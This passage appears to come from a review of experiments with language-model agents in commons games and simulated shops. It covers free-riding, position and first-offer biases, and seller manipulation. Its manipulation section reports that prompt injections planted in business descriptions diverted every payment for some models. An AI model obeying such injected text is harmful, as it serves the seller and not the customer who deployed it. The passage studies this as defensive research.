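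Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special reasoning training, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment that inspired the design. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. In one explanation it wrote that the others usually gave about ten tokens and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This calculation is correct for a single round, and it reflects a plan to benefit from the others' expected contributions rather than distrust of them. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices, but here they match its behaviour.

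The paper's title, which says reasoning models "become free-riders", is too broad for these results. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, almost never gave so little at low reasoning effort and never did at medium effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, although the last figure is from a single run. The evidence of heavy free-riding comes mainly from o1-mini, plus one run of o1-preview.

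The result is compatible with the GovSim replications, where reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning. In GovSim, even a selfish agent gains from restraint, but in a round of the public goods game it earns more by keeping its tokens unless the others reward or punish it. Better reasoning should therefore reduce overuse when it hurts the agent, and may increase overuse when it hurts others.

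### Populations of hundreds

Running a model for every move is expensive, so most of these experiments have fewer than ten agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by asking a model once to describe a strategy in words, then having that description turned into a short program that plays the whole game. They collected 512 programs from each of six models under each of two instructions, one asking for a "collective" strategy and the other for an "exploitative" one. Using programs let them run groups of up to 256 players and a simulated population of 512. But the programs can't exchange messages or revise their strategies during play.

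The programs played three games of 20 rounds each, choosing every round whether to cooperate or defect. The first was a public goods game in which contributions double. The second was a collective-risk game in which the group avoids a disaster if at least half of the players contribute. The third was a commons in which a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock grows back completely if everyone cooperates and is gone after one round if everyone defects.

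Willis and colleagues report that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when agents put their own gain first. In the commons, groups of programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini earned close to the minimum unless most of the programs had the collective instruction. Groups from the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B earned more. But Mistral wrote almost the same strategies under both instructions, so its "exploitative" agents did less harm largely because they weren't very exploitative. When every program had the collective instruction, Claude was the only model to reach the maximum in the commons at every group size. For Claude at least, the poor results therefore reflect instruction-following more than a general tendency to overuse the resource. DeepSeek R1 doesn't fit a simple rule about reasoning models, because its groups did well in the public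 goods game even when every program had the exploitative instruction.

Larger groups usually did worse, and in the commons this was true of every model. This is partly because group size changes the incentives. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four and about 3% of it in a group of 64. GPT-5 Mini also had its own problem in the collective-risk game, where it did extremely badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its programs relied on players taking turns, for example with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, and defected to punish anyone who missed a turn, even though the prompt had ruled out such schedules.

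Willis and colleagues then simulated how users might choose between agents. Each of 512 users started with a model and an instruction, and their agents played in groups of four or 64. The 64 users who earned the most kept their agents. The others copied users with probability proportional to those users' earnings, with occasional random changes. After up to 200 generations, the researchers recorded the most common combination of model and instruction. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size.

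In groups of 64, exploitative agents won every simulation of all three games, and the winners nearly always used Claude Haiku 4.5. The groups realised only 12% of the possible gain in the public goods game, 20% in the collective-risk game and 5% in the commons. In groups of four, exploitative agents won the public goods and collective-risk games, but collective agents won all 100 simulations of the commons. Groups made up entirely of cooperators earned far more there than other groups, so other agents copied them.

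These users see everyone's earnings and care about nothing else, so the simulation is a poor forecast of how real customers will behave. The results also depend on the simulation's details. In a later version of the paper, with three recent models and a different copying rule, many users in groups of four kept collective instructions (40% in one set of public goods simulations). Groups of 64 again did badly, achieving 4% to 23% of the possible gain.

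### Which explanation fits

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* provides the clearest evidence that miscalculation is not a complete explanation. In its game, four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit. The payoff rewards restraint more than GovSim's does, because each agent also earns a share of whatever is left in the pool. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o3 kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs. GPT-4o-mini had emptied the GovSim lake in the first month. The two games differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that payoffs affect how much a model takes.

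The study then made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything that remains. GPT-5's pools now collapsed in all five runs, after 3.8 rounds on average, and GPT-4o-mini's lasted one round. The pool grew back by the same rule as before, so a failure to understand regrowth can't explain the change. GPT-5's pool survived every run with a "boss", who also moved last but could take at most $30, so moving last wasn't enough to cause GPT-5's collapses. The pool of GPT-4o, an older model, survived all five runs even with a king.

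So some overuse may well disappear as models improve. An explicit safe limit helped weak models in GovSim, and extra reasoning helped Gemini with the energy reserve. But there is little reason to expect the same when an agent gains by taking or is instructed to exploit the others, and a more capable model may then do more damage. Most of the recent models in the energy and population studies are small, cheap versions, so their results are weak evidence of how the largest current models would play.

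Distrust remains the least tested of the three explanations. The agents sharing the energy reserve couldn't see what the others took, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews and failed coordination could all have produced the same decline. One way to isolate distrust would be to replace three of the four households with simple programs that always draw a sustainable amount, and to tell the remaining agent that they do. If it still drained the reserve, distrust couldn't be the reason.

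## A simulated restaurant market: Magentic Marketplace

While agents in a commons mainly have to decide how much to take, a buying agent in a market has to find out what different sellers offer, compare them and pick one. Magentic Marketplace is a program for studying how well language models do this when the sellers are also language models. Microsoft's paper on it is dated 31 October 2025, and the code is free to download. The main runs had 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses.

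### How an order works

Each customer has an "assistant agent" and each business has a "service agent". The agents communicate through a central server, where they can search, send text messages, send order proposals, pay, and fetch new messages.

Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant writes a search query and gets back a list of restaurants with short descriptions. It then messages some of them to ask about their prices and whether they have live music. The restaurants' agents can see their own menus and amenities but not the customer's budget. They reply by text, and when one is ready to sell, it sends an order proposal, a structured offer that lists the dishes, quantities and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying.

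Only the assistants can search, so a restaurant can't approach a customer who hasn't written to it. Replies arrive at different times, and the server sets no deadline for offers. After sending its questions, an assistant checks for new messages, and each time it finds a proposal it has to decide whether to pay or keep waiting.

### Invented restaurants and a measure of welfare

One version of the market has Mexican restaurants and the other has home-improvement contractors. Microsoft invented all the data, using a language model to write the names, descriptions and customer requests. The program that generates the data gives each dish an average price and a spread, and uses them to draw each restaurant's price independently. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities. For each customer, the program creates several restaurants that serve the right dishes, but only some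 have the right amenities. It also makes sure no customer's order contains another's, so a proposal tailored to one customer can't satisfy another by accident.

The customer's gain from a purchase, or utility, is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is the value of a satisfactory order, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the dishes. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any of them. If the dishes cost 10 on average, V is 20. A customer who pays 11 at a suitable restaurant gains 9. One who pays 8 at a restaurant without the live music she asked for loses 8, because the meal counts as worthless. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

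Under this formula, overpaying by 1 lowers the customer's welfare by 1, while a missing amenity lowers it by 20, the meal's full value. The welfare scores therefore mostly reflect whether the agents found suitable restaurants. Many real customers would still enjoy a dinner without an amenity they wanted, such as a band. Microsoft describes the set-up as a starting point in its online summary and invites other researchers to add richer measures.

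The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing among the restaurants that serve the right dishes. The first rule picks one at random and the second picks the cheapest, both without considering amenities. The third picks at random among the restaurants that also have the right amenities, and the fourth picks the cheapest of those, which gives the best possible result. An agent that beats the first two rules has therefore benefited from asking questions.

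The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

### Ideal and realistic search

The first experiment tested how much the agents depend on good search results. In the "perfect search" condition, the program gave each assistant the three best-matching restaurants, so the assistant only had to question them and choose. In the "lexical search" condition, the assistant wrote its own query and got back pages of ten restaurants, many of them unsuitable.

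With perfect search, the best models came close to the optimum. These were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash according to Microsoft's paper, but GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models according to the Microsoft summary. These models also beat random choice among the fully suitable restaurants, so price must have had some influence on their choices. With lexical search, all the proprietary models still beat the first two rules, but they did worse than with perfect search.

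Among the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search. Qwen3-4B was competitive when search was perfect but much worse when it was lexical. Qwen3-14B did badly with both, mostly because it couldn't operate the market. In the seven trials the researchers read, it sometimes stopped before paying, bought from restaurants without any criteria for choosing, or criticised its own actions as it carried them out.

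### More options and worse choices

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, which changed the consideration set, the options an agent looks at before choosing. Welfare fell for every model as the number of results rose, even though a software agent can read a list of 100 restaurants in seconds. The approximate figures in this table come from Microsoft's summary. The chart there shows an optimum of about 2,200, or $22 per customer.

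| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 | −30% to −45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | −8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | −67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | −6% |

GPT-5's figure is a range because it is 1,400 in the summary's text but about 1,100 in its chart. The paper reports a fall of 44%, which fits the chart. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so the fall may be larger than it would be at the model's usual settings.

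Microsoft calls this a "paradox of choice", after the idea that people can choose worse when they have more options. Contacting too few restaurants doesn't fully explain why the agents did worse. With 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 110 messages per customer and still lost a fifth of its welfare. GPT-4.1 sent fewer than about ten, however long the list was, and lost only 8%. It apparently chose well which restaurants to contact. Claude Sonnet 4 sent 10 to 15 messages, often to restaurants that didn't have what the customer wanted.

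The researchers suggest that conversations with unsuitable restaurants fill the agent's working text with irrelevant material and make the first proposals to arrive more likely to be bad, so an agent that tends to accept early proposals will buy the wrong meal. This can't fully explain Gemini's results. If it had written to 100 restaurants, three of them suitable, and paid whichever answered first, it would have chosen a suitable one only about 3% of the time. It kept about four-fifths of its welfare, so it must have rejected many unsuitable offers.

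The researchers also think the effect may come from how their design interacts with the limits of current agents. If so, a different market might not have it. One obvious possible cause is the ranking of search results. If the best matches always came first, an agent could ignore the other 97.

### The advantage of answering first

In another experiment, the researchers recorded whether the assistants bought from the first, second or third business to send a proposal. These are the shares in Microsoft's summary, apparently for the restaurant market.

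| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14B completed no purchases. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias in the paper, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

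Microsoft summarises the result as a 10 to 30 times advantage for businesses that respond first. The ratio is how often agents chose the first proposal divided by how often they chose the third. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is 93.3 divided by 6.7, or 14. For GPT-4.1 it is only 4.5 in the contractor market. The ratio can't be calculated where no agent chose the third proposal.

The exact ratio also depends on very few purchases. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made 15 purchases, perhaps for three customers in each of five runs. In that case, Claude chose the first proposal 14 times and the third once. If one more purchase had gone to the third proposal instead of the first, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. Chance is unlikely to explain the bias itself, since an agent choosing at random among three proposals would have about a 1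 in 460,000 probability of taking the first at least 14 times out of 15. GPT-4.1's 60% is weaker evidence of bias, because random choice would produce nine or more out of 15 about 3% of the time.

The order of arrival matters because the assistant can buy before it has seen every offer. Suppose it writes to three restaurants and restaurant A answers first. When the assistant checks its messages, it finds one proposal and can either pay or check again later. The models usually paid before the proposals from B and C arrived. They stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer, which Microsoft describes as "satisficing", so they could choose A without liking its offer better than the others.

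Both proprietary and open models showed the bias, so the researchers suspect that language models in general struggle with decisions that unfold over time. But all the models ran in the same simple scaffold with the same kind of instructions. A different prompt, or a software rule blocking payment until three proposals had arrived, might have changed the result with the same models.

### Why this rewards speed

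Suppose a meal is worth 20 to a customer, and her agent is offered a price of 15 and later a price of 10. If the agent accepts the first offer, she gains 20 − 15 = 5, which is half of the 20 − 10 = 10 she would have gained if it had waited.

If both restaurants have the same costs, the bias only moves money from the customer to the faster restaurant, as in the earlier lamp example. This is still a loss by Microsoft's measure, which includes only buyers. The combined surplus of buyers and sellers would also fall if the faster restaurant had higher costs or left out something the customer needed.

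The slower restaurant can't win the sale by lowering its price from 10 to 9, because the customer's agent never sees the offer. It would do better to spend the money on a faster computer. The faster restaurant could raise its price towards 20 and keep the customer, if her agent accepts any offer that leaves her a small gain. If many customers used such agents, restaurants would compete to answer quickly and would have little reason to improve their food or lower their prices.

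That is a prediction, because the restaurants in the simulation didn't learn from earlier sales or change their behaviour. Microsoft acknowledges that its markets were static. The paper's abstract also claims an advantage for "response speed over quality", but the ratio of 10 to 30 measures only the effect of arrival order, not how much worse the first offer could have been before the agents turned it down. If all three offers were equally good, customers lost nothing by taking the first one.

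Even when offers differ, an agent that takes the first suitable one may lose little on average. If prices follow a bell curve, the cheapest of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose an order is worth 20 to the customer and costs 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that takes the first suitable offer would then give up about 8% of the gain it could have had by comparing all three. This helps explain how models with such a strong bias could come close to the optimum with perfect search, where every restaurant on the list was a good match.

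The same experiment suggests that the agents compared restaurants more than the first-proposal rates imply. An agent that paid the first suitable restaurant to answer should do about as well as one that picked a suitable restaurant at random, unless cheaper restaurants answered faster. The best models did better than this random choice. They may have asked about prices by text and chosen a restaurant before any formal proposal arrived.

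### Place in the search results

To test the effect of search rank separately, the researchers gave the assistants three identical businesses and varied only their order in the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about a third of the time, so they had no clear position bias. Qwen3-4B chose the last business in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

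Qwen3-4B favoured the last business in a list of search results but the first to make a proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias when choosing among proposals and almost none when choosing from search results. This is probably because search results arrive all at once, so a capable model can read them all before acting, while proposals arrive one by one.

The two effects could still combine in a real market. If an agent contacted businesses in list order and waited for each to reply, the top business would usually make the first offer, and a platform could sell the top position. Microsoft warns that search ordering becomes critical when agents favour the first proposal. The effects don't seem to have combined for the stronger models in the test, since the business at the top of the list won no more often than the others.

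### Collecting the offers before showing them

One remedy is for the platform to hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them together. A restaurant that met the deadline would then gain nothing by answering faster. Microsoft didn't report a test of this rule, and no later study appears to have tried it in Magentic Marketplace or to have rerun the market with models released in 2026. In a later talk, Gagan Bansal of Microsoft repeated that 80 to 100% of agents took the first proposal and called the findings early.

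Some indirect evidence suggests that the remedy would help. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, based on 179 real hotels in New York. The models saw the options together, and he repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' features to some extent, although one still picked the first option 81% of the time.

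Kireyev presents this as a check for Magentic's first-proposal effect, but the hotels appear on the page all at once, so he tested something closer to the effect of search rank. His results are more useful as evidence about the remedy of showing offers side by side. They suggest that most models would then compare the offers, but that the weakest would favor the seller at the top of the page instead of the fastest one, unless the platform shuffled the offers.

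Collecting offers works well if the agents' only problem is that they stop looking too soon. It may work less well if the first offer also changes what they consider a good price, an effect called anchoring. An anchored agent that saw offers of 15 and 12 together might still take 12 without asking for less. Struski and colleagues saw something like anchoring in the trading experiment described earlier. The first side to make an offer asked for widely varying prices, and agents on the other side then nearly always opened at their own private limit. For example, a buyer willing to pay at most $3.00 would start by bidding $3.00. In that experiment the first offer affected what the other agents proposed, whereas in Magentic Marketplace it affected when agents stopped looking.

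Some simulated markets already use sealed offers. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants bid simultaneously for each of 24 customers, without seeing one another's bids. The rules make each customer take the offer with the highest utility, so speed can't matter, but the study also can't show how well a language model would choose from the same offers. Sealed bids also realised far more of the possible gains than random pairing in Chupilkin's markets, which had quite different rules.

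A deadline also has drawbacks. A hungry customer may prefer an adequate meal now to a slightly cheaper one in ten minutes. And when an agent contacts businesses directly, no platform holds the offers, so the agent itself has to wait.

Training might make agents less likely to commit early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent sold an item to one of three buyers, who all opened with low bids of $9.00 to $10.50. The untrained model settled on one buyer early. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, it spent its first three turns quoting the list price of $34.99 to each buyer in turn to see who might pay more. This evidence is limited to transcripts of negotiations in which the agent was the seller.

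Microsoft recommends keeping people involved, especially in expensive transactions. Asking a customer to approve each payment would catch some bad purchases, such as an order from a restaurant without parking. But she wouldn't know that a cheaper offer was about to arrive, because she would see only the offer her agent had found.

### Sellers that manipulate the buyer

In the manipulation experiment, the researchers added misleading text to a business's description, which assistants read in the search results. They compared five tactics with an honest description. Three used persuasion: false credentials, invented popularity and frightening claims about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, one weaker and one stronger. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business and how many went to the others.

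| Model | Persuasion and false credentials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | All payments diverted |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase in payments | All payments diverted |
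| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase in payments | All payments diverted |

Some of these entries are less certain because Microsoft's accounts don't fully agree. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 resisted most tactics, but a chart caption in the Microsoft summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini. The summary mentions only GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B as affected by ordinary persuasion, while the paper also includes GPT-4o. The stronger prompt injection apparently reduced Gemini's payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of three. All accounts agree that prompt injection diverted the payments of GPT-4o and the two small models, and that Claude resisted it.

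The persuasion results are a little surprising, because the agents were told to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. An award should have made no difference, even if it was genuine. An agent that gave more attention to a restaurant because of its supposed awards was not following its instructions. False claims about the product itself are a harder problem, because an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still buy something that doesn't match the description.

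Prompt injection is a different kind of failure, since the agent obeys the seller as if it were working for the seller. A restaurant that can hijack agents this way doesn't need to offer a low price or answer quickly. If thousands of customers use agents built on the same model, one successful injection may work on all of them.

The Claude model in the experiment resisted the five tactics, but that doesn't prove it is secure. The researchers wrote the misleading descriptions in advance, and the businesses never changed them. A real attacker could try hundreds of versions and keep whichever brought in the most orders.

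*Toolflation* (2026) studies sellers' descriptions with much newer models. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, act as buyers and choose among software tools to answer questions. The seller agents run on five models, including Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The buyers answer 360 questions in every round and make 166,320 choices in all, and two other models check the sellers' descriptions for unsupported claims. According to the paper's full title, the sellers distort these markets through "spontaneous generative engine optimization", meaning that, without being told to, they word text so that AI systems will favour it. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the researchers wrote the manipulation themselves.

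## A mock online shop: how position, labels and wording steer a buying agent

Agents in Magentic Marketplace can question several sellers before they pay, but much online shopping only involves choosing from a page of listings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to measure how each element of such a page affects what an agent buys. They tested mainly Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later added newer models.

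### One page, eight products

The shop shows eight products in two rows of four. The researchers copied the listings from Amazon in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent takes a screenshot of the page and picks one product to buy. The researchers tell it that the customer has no particular requirements and that it should choose what would suit a typical person. It can't open product pages, read reviews or scroll for more options.

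In a real shop, a product at the top of the page may sell well because of its position, or it may be at the top because it sells well. ACES separates these two effects by randomising the page. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions with the products in random order. They multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.74 and 1.35, and also varied the ratings and the number of reviews. They put "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X remaining" labels on products at random. Because the labels are unrelated to product quality, any extra sales they bring must come from the labels themselves.

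### Simple tests

Before running these experiments, the researchers checked whether the agents could stay within a budget or buy a given colour or brand. The newest models almost never failed. In a second set of tests, the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. The agents got no hint about what to look for. The table, which draws on slides by Allouah and colleagues, shows how often each model chose the wrong product.

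| Model | Missed the cheaper product | Missed the higher-rated product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% |

An agent choosing at random among eight products would fail 87.5% of the time, and even the weakest models did better than that. Newer models usually improved on older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product more often than its predecessor did. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, reports that some models detected the small differences but treated them as insignificant or as display errors.

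A customer loses very little when her agent ignores a 1% discount. These failures matter more to sellers, who can't rely on a small price cut to win a sale. When prices varied widely, no model missed the cheapest product more than 6.5% of the time. According to *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, an account of the later version of the study on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, models from December 2025 almost never failed the simple tests.

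### The choice model

To analyse the randomised pages, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose among products. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

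If all eight products have the same score, each has a 12.5% chance of being chosen. Moving one of them to a position with a coefficient of 0.7 adds 0.7 to its score. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, that product becomes about twice as likely to be chosen as each of the other seven, and its chance rises to 2 / (2 + 7), or about 22%.

The researchers estimated the coefficients from nearly 4,000 choices per model, on pages where products differed in many ways at once. The coefficients don't predict choices well when products are almost identical. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient implies that a product 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones would be chosen just under 13% of the time, but in the simple test Claude chose it 99.5% of the time.

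### Position on the page

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. This table shows the share a product would get in each position if the products were otherwise equal, calculated from the coefficients in the October 2025 version of the paper. Given the problem with near-identical products, the figures are best read as a measure of how strong each preference is.

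| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

The top left corner is by far the best position for a product when the buyer is GPT-4.1, but with Claude a product there gets slightly less than an equal share of purchases. If a shop sold its first slot to advertisers, the slot's value would depend on which model the customer uses.

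Moving a product from the bottom row to the top increases its appeal to Claude about as much as adding a quarter of a star to its rating. Allouah and colleagues calculate that a seller who made this move could roughly double the price and still sell as much to Claude or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini. The doubling is an extrapolation, because only about one price in a hundred in the experiment was twice its original level.

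An agent may have a good reason to favour the top row, since real shops often put popular products there and the standard instructions didn't mention that the order was random. But this doesn't explain why one model favours products on the left and another favours those on the right.

The researchers then replaced the page with a plain text list of the same product data, the kind of feed a shop might send directly to agents, and the bias remained. Claude's coefficients imply that, all else being equal, it would choose the first product about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. So the bias doesn't depend on reading a screenshot, but its pattern varies with the format. Claude avoided the first column on the page but favoured the first item in the list. Telling the agents to ignore position weakened the bias only slightly.

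These results seem to conflict with those from Magentic Marketplace, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no clear preference among three identical businesses in a search list. But the tasks differed, since an agent in Magentic Marketplace could contact all three businesses before buying, while an agent in ACES has to choose after seeing eight products once.

Studies from 2026 suggest that position bias is often small but varies a lot between models and settings. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, on average. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products gave them little other basis for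 choosing. When the agents looked at images, position determined nearly every choice.

More reasoning may reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a listing's rank had less effect on whether they inspected it. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. A customer's exposure to the bias may therefore depend on a setting she never sees, and a provider that reduces reasoning to save money could make the bias worse.

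### Sponsored products and the shop's own picks

Each label affected all three models in the same direction. This table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The page figures are from the paper, and the text-list figures follow from the coefficients on the researchers' slides.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
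| Sponsored, on the page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored, in the text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Overall Pick, on the page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Overall Pick, in the text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |

A warning on the page that only a few items remained, which shops use to hurry people, had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and slightly reduced Gemini's purchases.

Advertising to agents may still be worth the money despite the small penalty for sponsored products. An advertiser usually pays for a better position along with the label, and on the page the gain from the top row is larger than the loss from the label for all three models. In the text list, GPT-4.1's penalty is so large that even first place wouldn't make up for it.

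The larger effects in the text list may come partly from its prompt, which included an instruction to consider "any special tags or offers". The prompt for the page didn't mention labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the format.

"Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement, and its effect is large enough to matter for competition. Agents can reasonably trust the label if the shop gives it to good products, but a shop could also give it to its own brand or to whichever seller pays the highest commission. The agents in ACES could not tell the difference. They relied on the label less when the researchers told them to ignore position and prioritise price, so a customer who states her priorities may be harder to steer than one who asks for "a good stapler".

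### Concentrated demand and model updates

Models also differed in which products they chose most often. When the researchers changed only the positions of the listings, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories, a few products accounted for nearly all the sales, and no agent ever bought the Arrow stapler.

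The simulation repeats one vague request. Real customers have different budgets and tastes, which their agents might know, so demand would probably be less concentrated. The risk of concentrated demand is greatest for products like staplers, where many people wouldn't bother to specify what they want. Human shoppers also concentrate on popular products, and without a human comparison group, the study can't show whether the agents did so more.

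A model update can change which products a buying agent picks. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview had favoured the bottom row, while the final version favoured the top, and sales shifted between products even though the shop hadn't changed.

The later version of the study found larger shifts, according to Agile Brand Guide. The Fitbit's share rose to about 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 and fell to 6% with GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1 had chosen one brand of iPhone case 63% of the time, but GPT-5.1 chose a different brand 95% of the time. The position GPT-4.1 chose most often was the one GPT-5.1 chose least often. Claude Opus is a larger model than Claude Sonnet, so the Claude comparison does not purely reflect an update. But if customers switched from Sonnet to Opus, the watch's maker would be affected just as it would by an update.

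### When the seller rewrites the description

If agents respond to wording, sellers have a reason to write for them. To test this, the researchers recorded an agent's purchases in 200 trials per category, then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They showed a second model, acting as the seller, the page, the product's features and every product's market share. It rewrote the product's description to appeal to the buyer, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the same 200 trials with the new text.

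The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the rewrite made no statistically significant difference. The other six had large gains:

| Buying agent | Product | Gain in market share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone case | +23.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | +21.8 points |
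| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | +16.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | +15.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone case | +9.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | +9.0 points |

If each average gives the eight categories equal weight, these six cases account for nearly all of the gain, and the other 18 rose by only about half a point on average. Some of those 18 may still have had a real effect of a few points, which is hard to detect in 200 trials. A seller who rewrites a listing once will therefore probably see little change, but real sellers can test many versions and would have a good chance of finding one that works.

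Agile Brand Guide reports that in the later version, a single rewrite significantly increased sales in about a third of cases, while some rewrites reduced sales with particular models. Some successful changes were very simple, such as putting "Office" at the front of a lamp's title or adding "Fitness" to a watch's.

Rewriting a product's description can help the buyer's agent choose better if it adds a detail the buyer cares about, such as a lamp's adjustable brightness. The seller agent in ACES worked from a list of the product's real features, so some of its rewrites may have added useful facts. The benefit of adding the word "Office" is more doubtful. Every product on the page was already an office lamp, so the word gave the agent almost no reason to prefer the lamp that had it.

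A gain in sales doesn't show which of these cases occurred. Shares add up to 100%, so one seller's gain is a loss for the others, and ACES doesn't assign products a value that would show whether the buyer ended up better off. One possible test is to give the agent the full list of features for all eight products and then change only the wording of one description. If that product's sales still rise, the increase comes from a quirk of the model, since the agent already had the facts.

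Another test would be to let all eight sellers rewrite their descriptions. If the rewrites mainly add missing facts, buyers should end up with more suitable products. If the rewrites only exploit the model, the sellers' gains may largely cancel out, and they will have paid for the rewriting without selling more. Allouah and colleagues changed only one product at a time and leave open whether the gains would grow or shrink if several sellers rewrote their descriptions.

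## Simulated markets in which sellers know more than buyers

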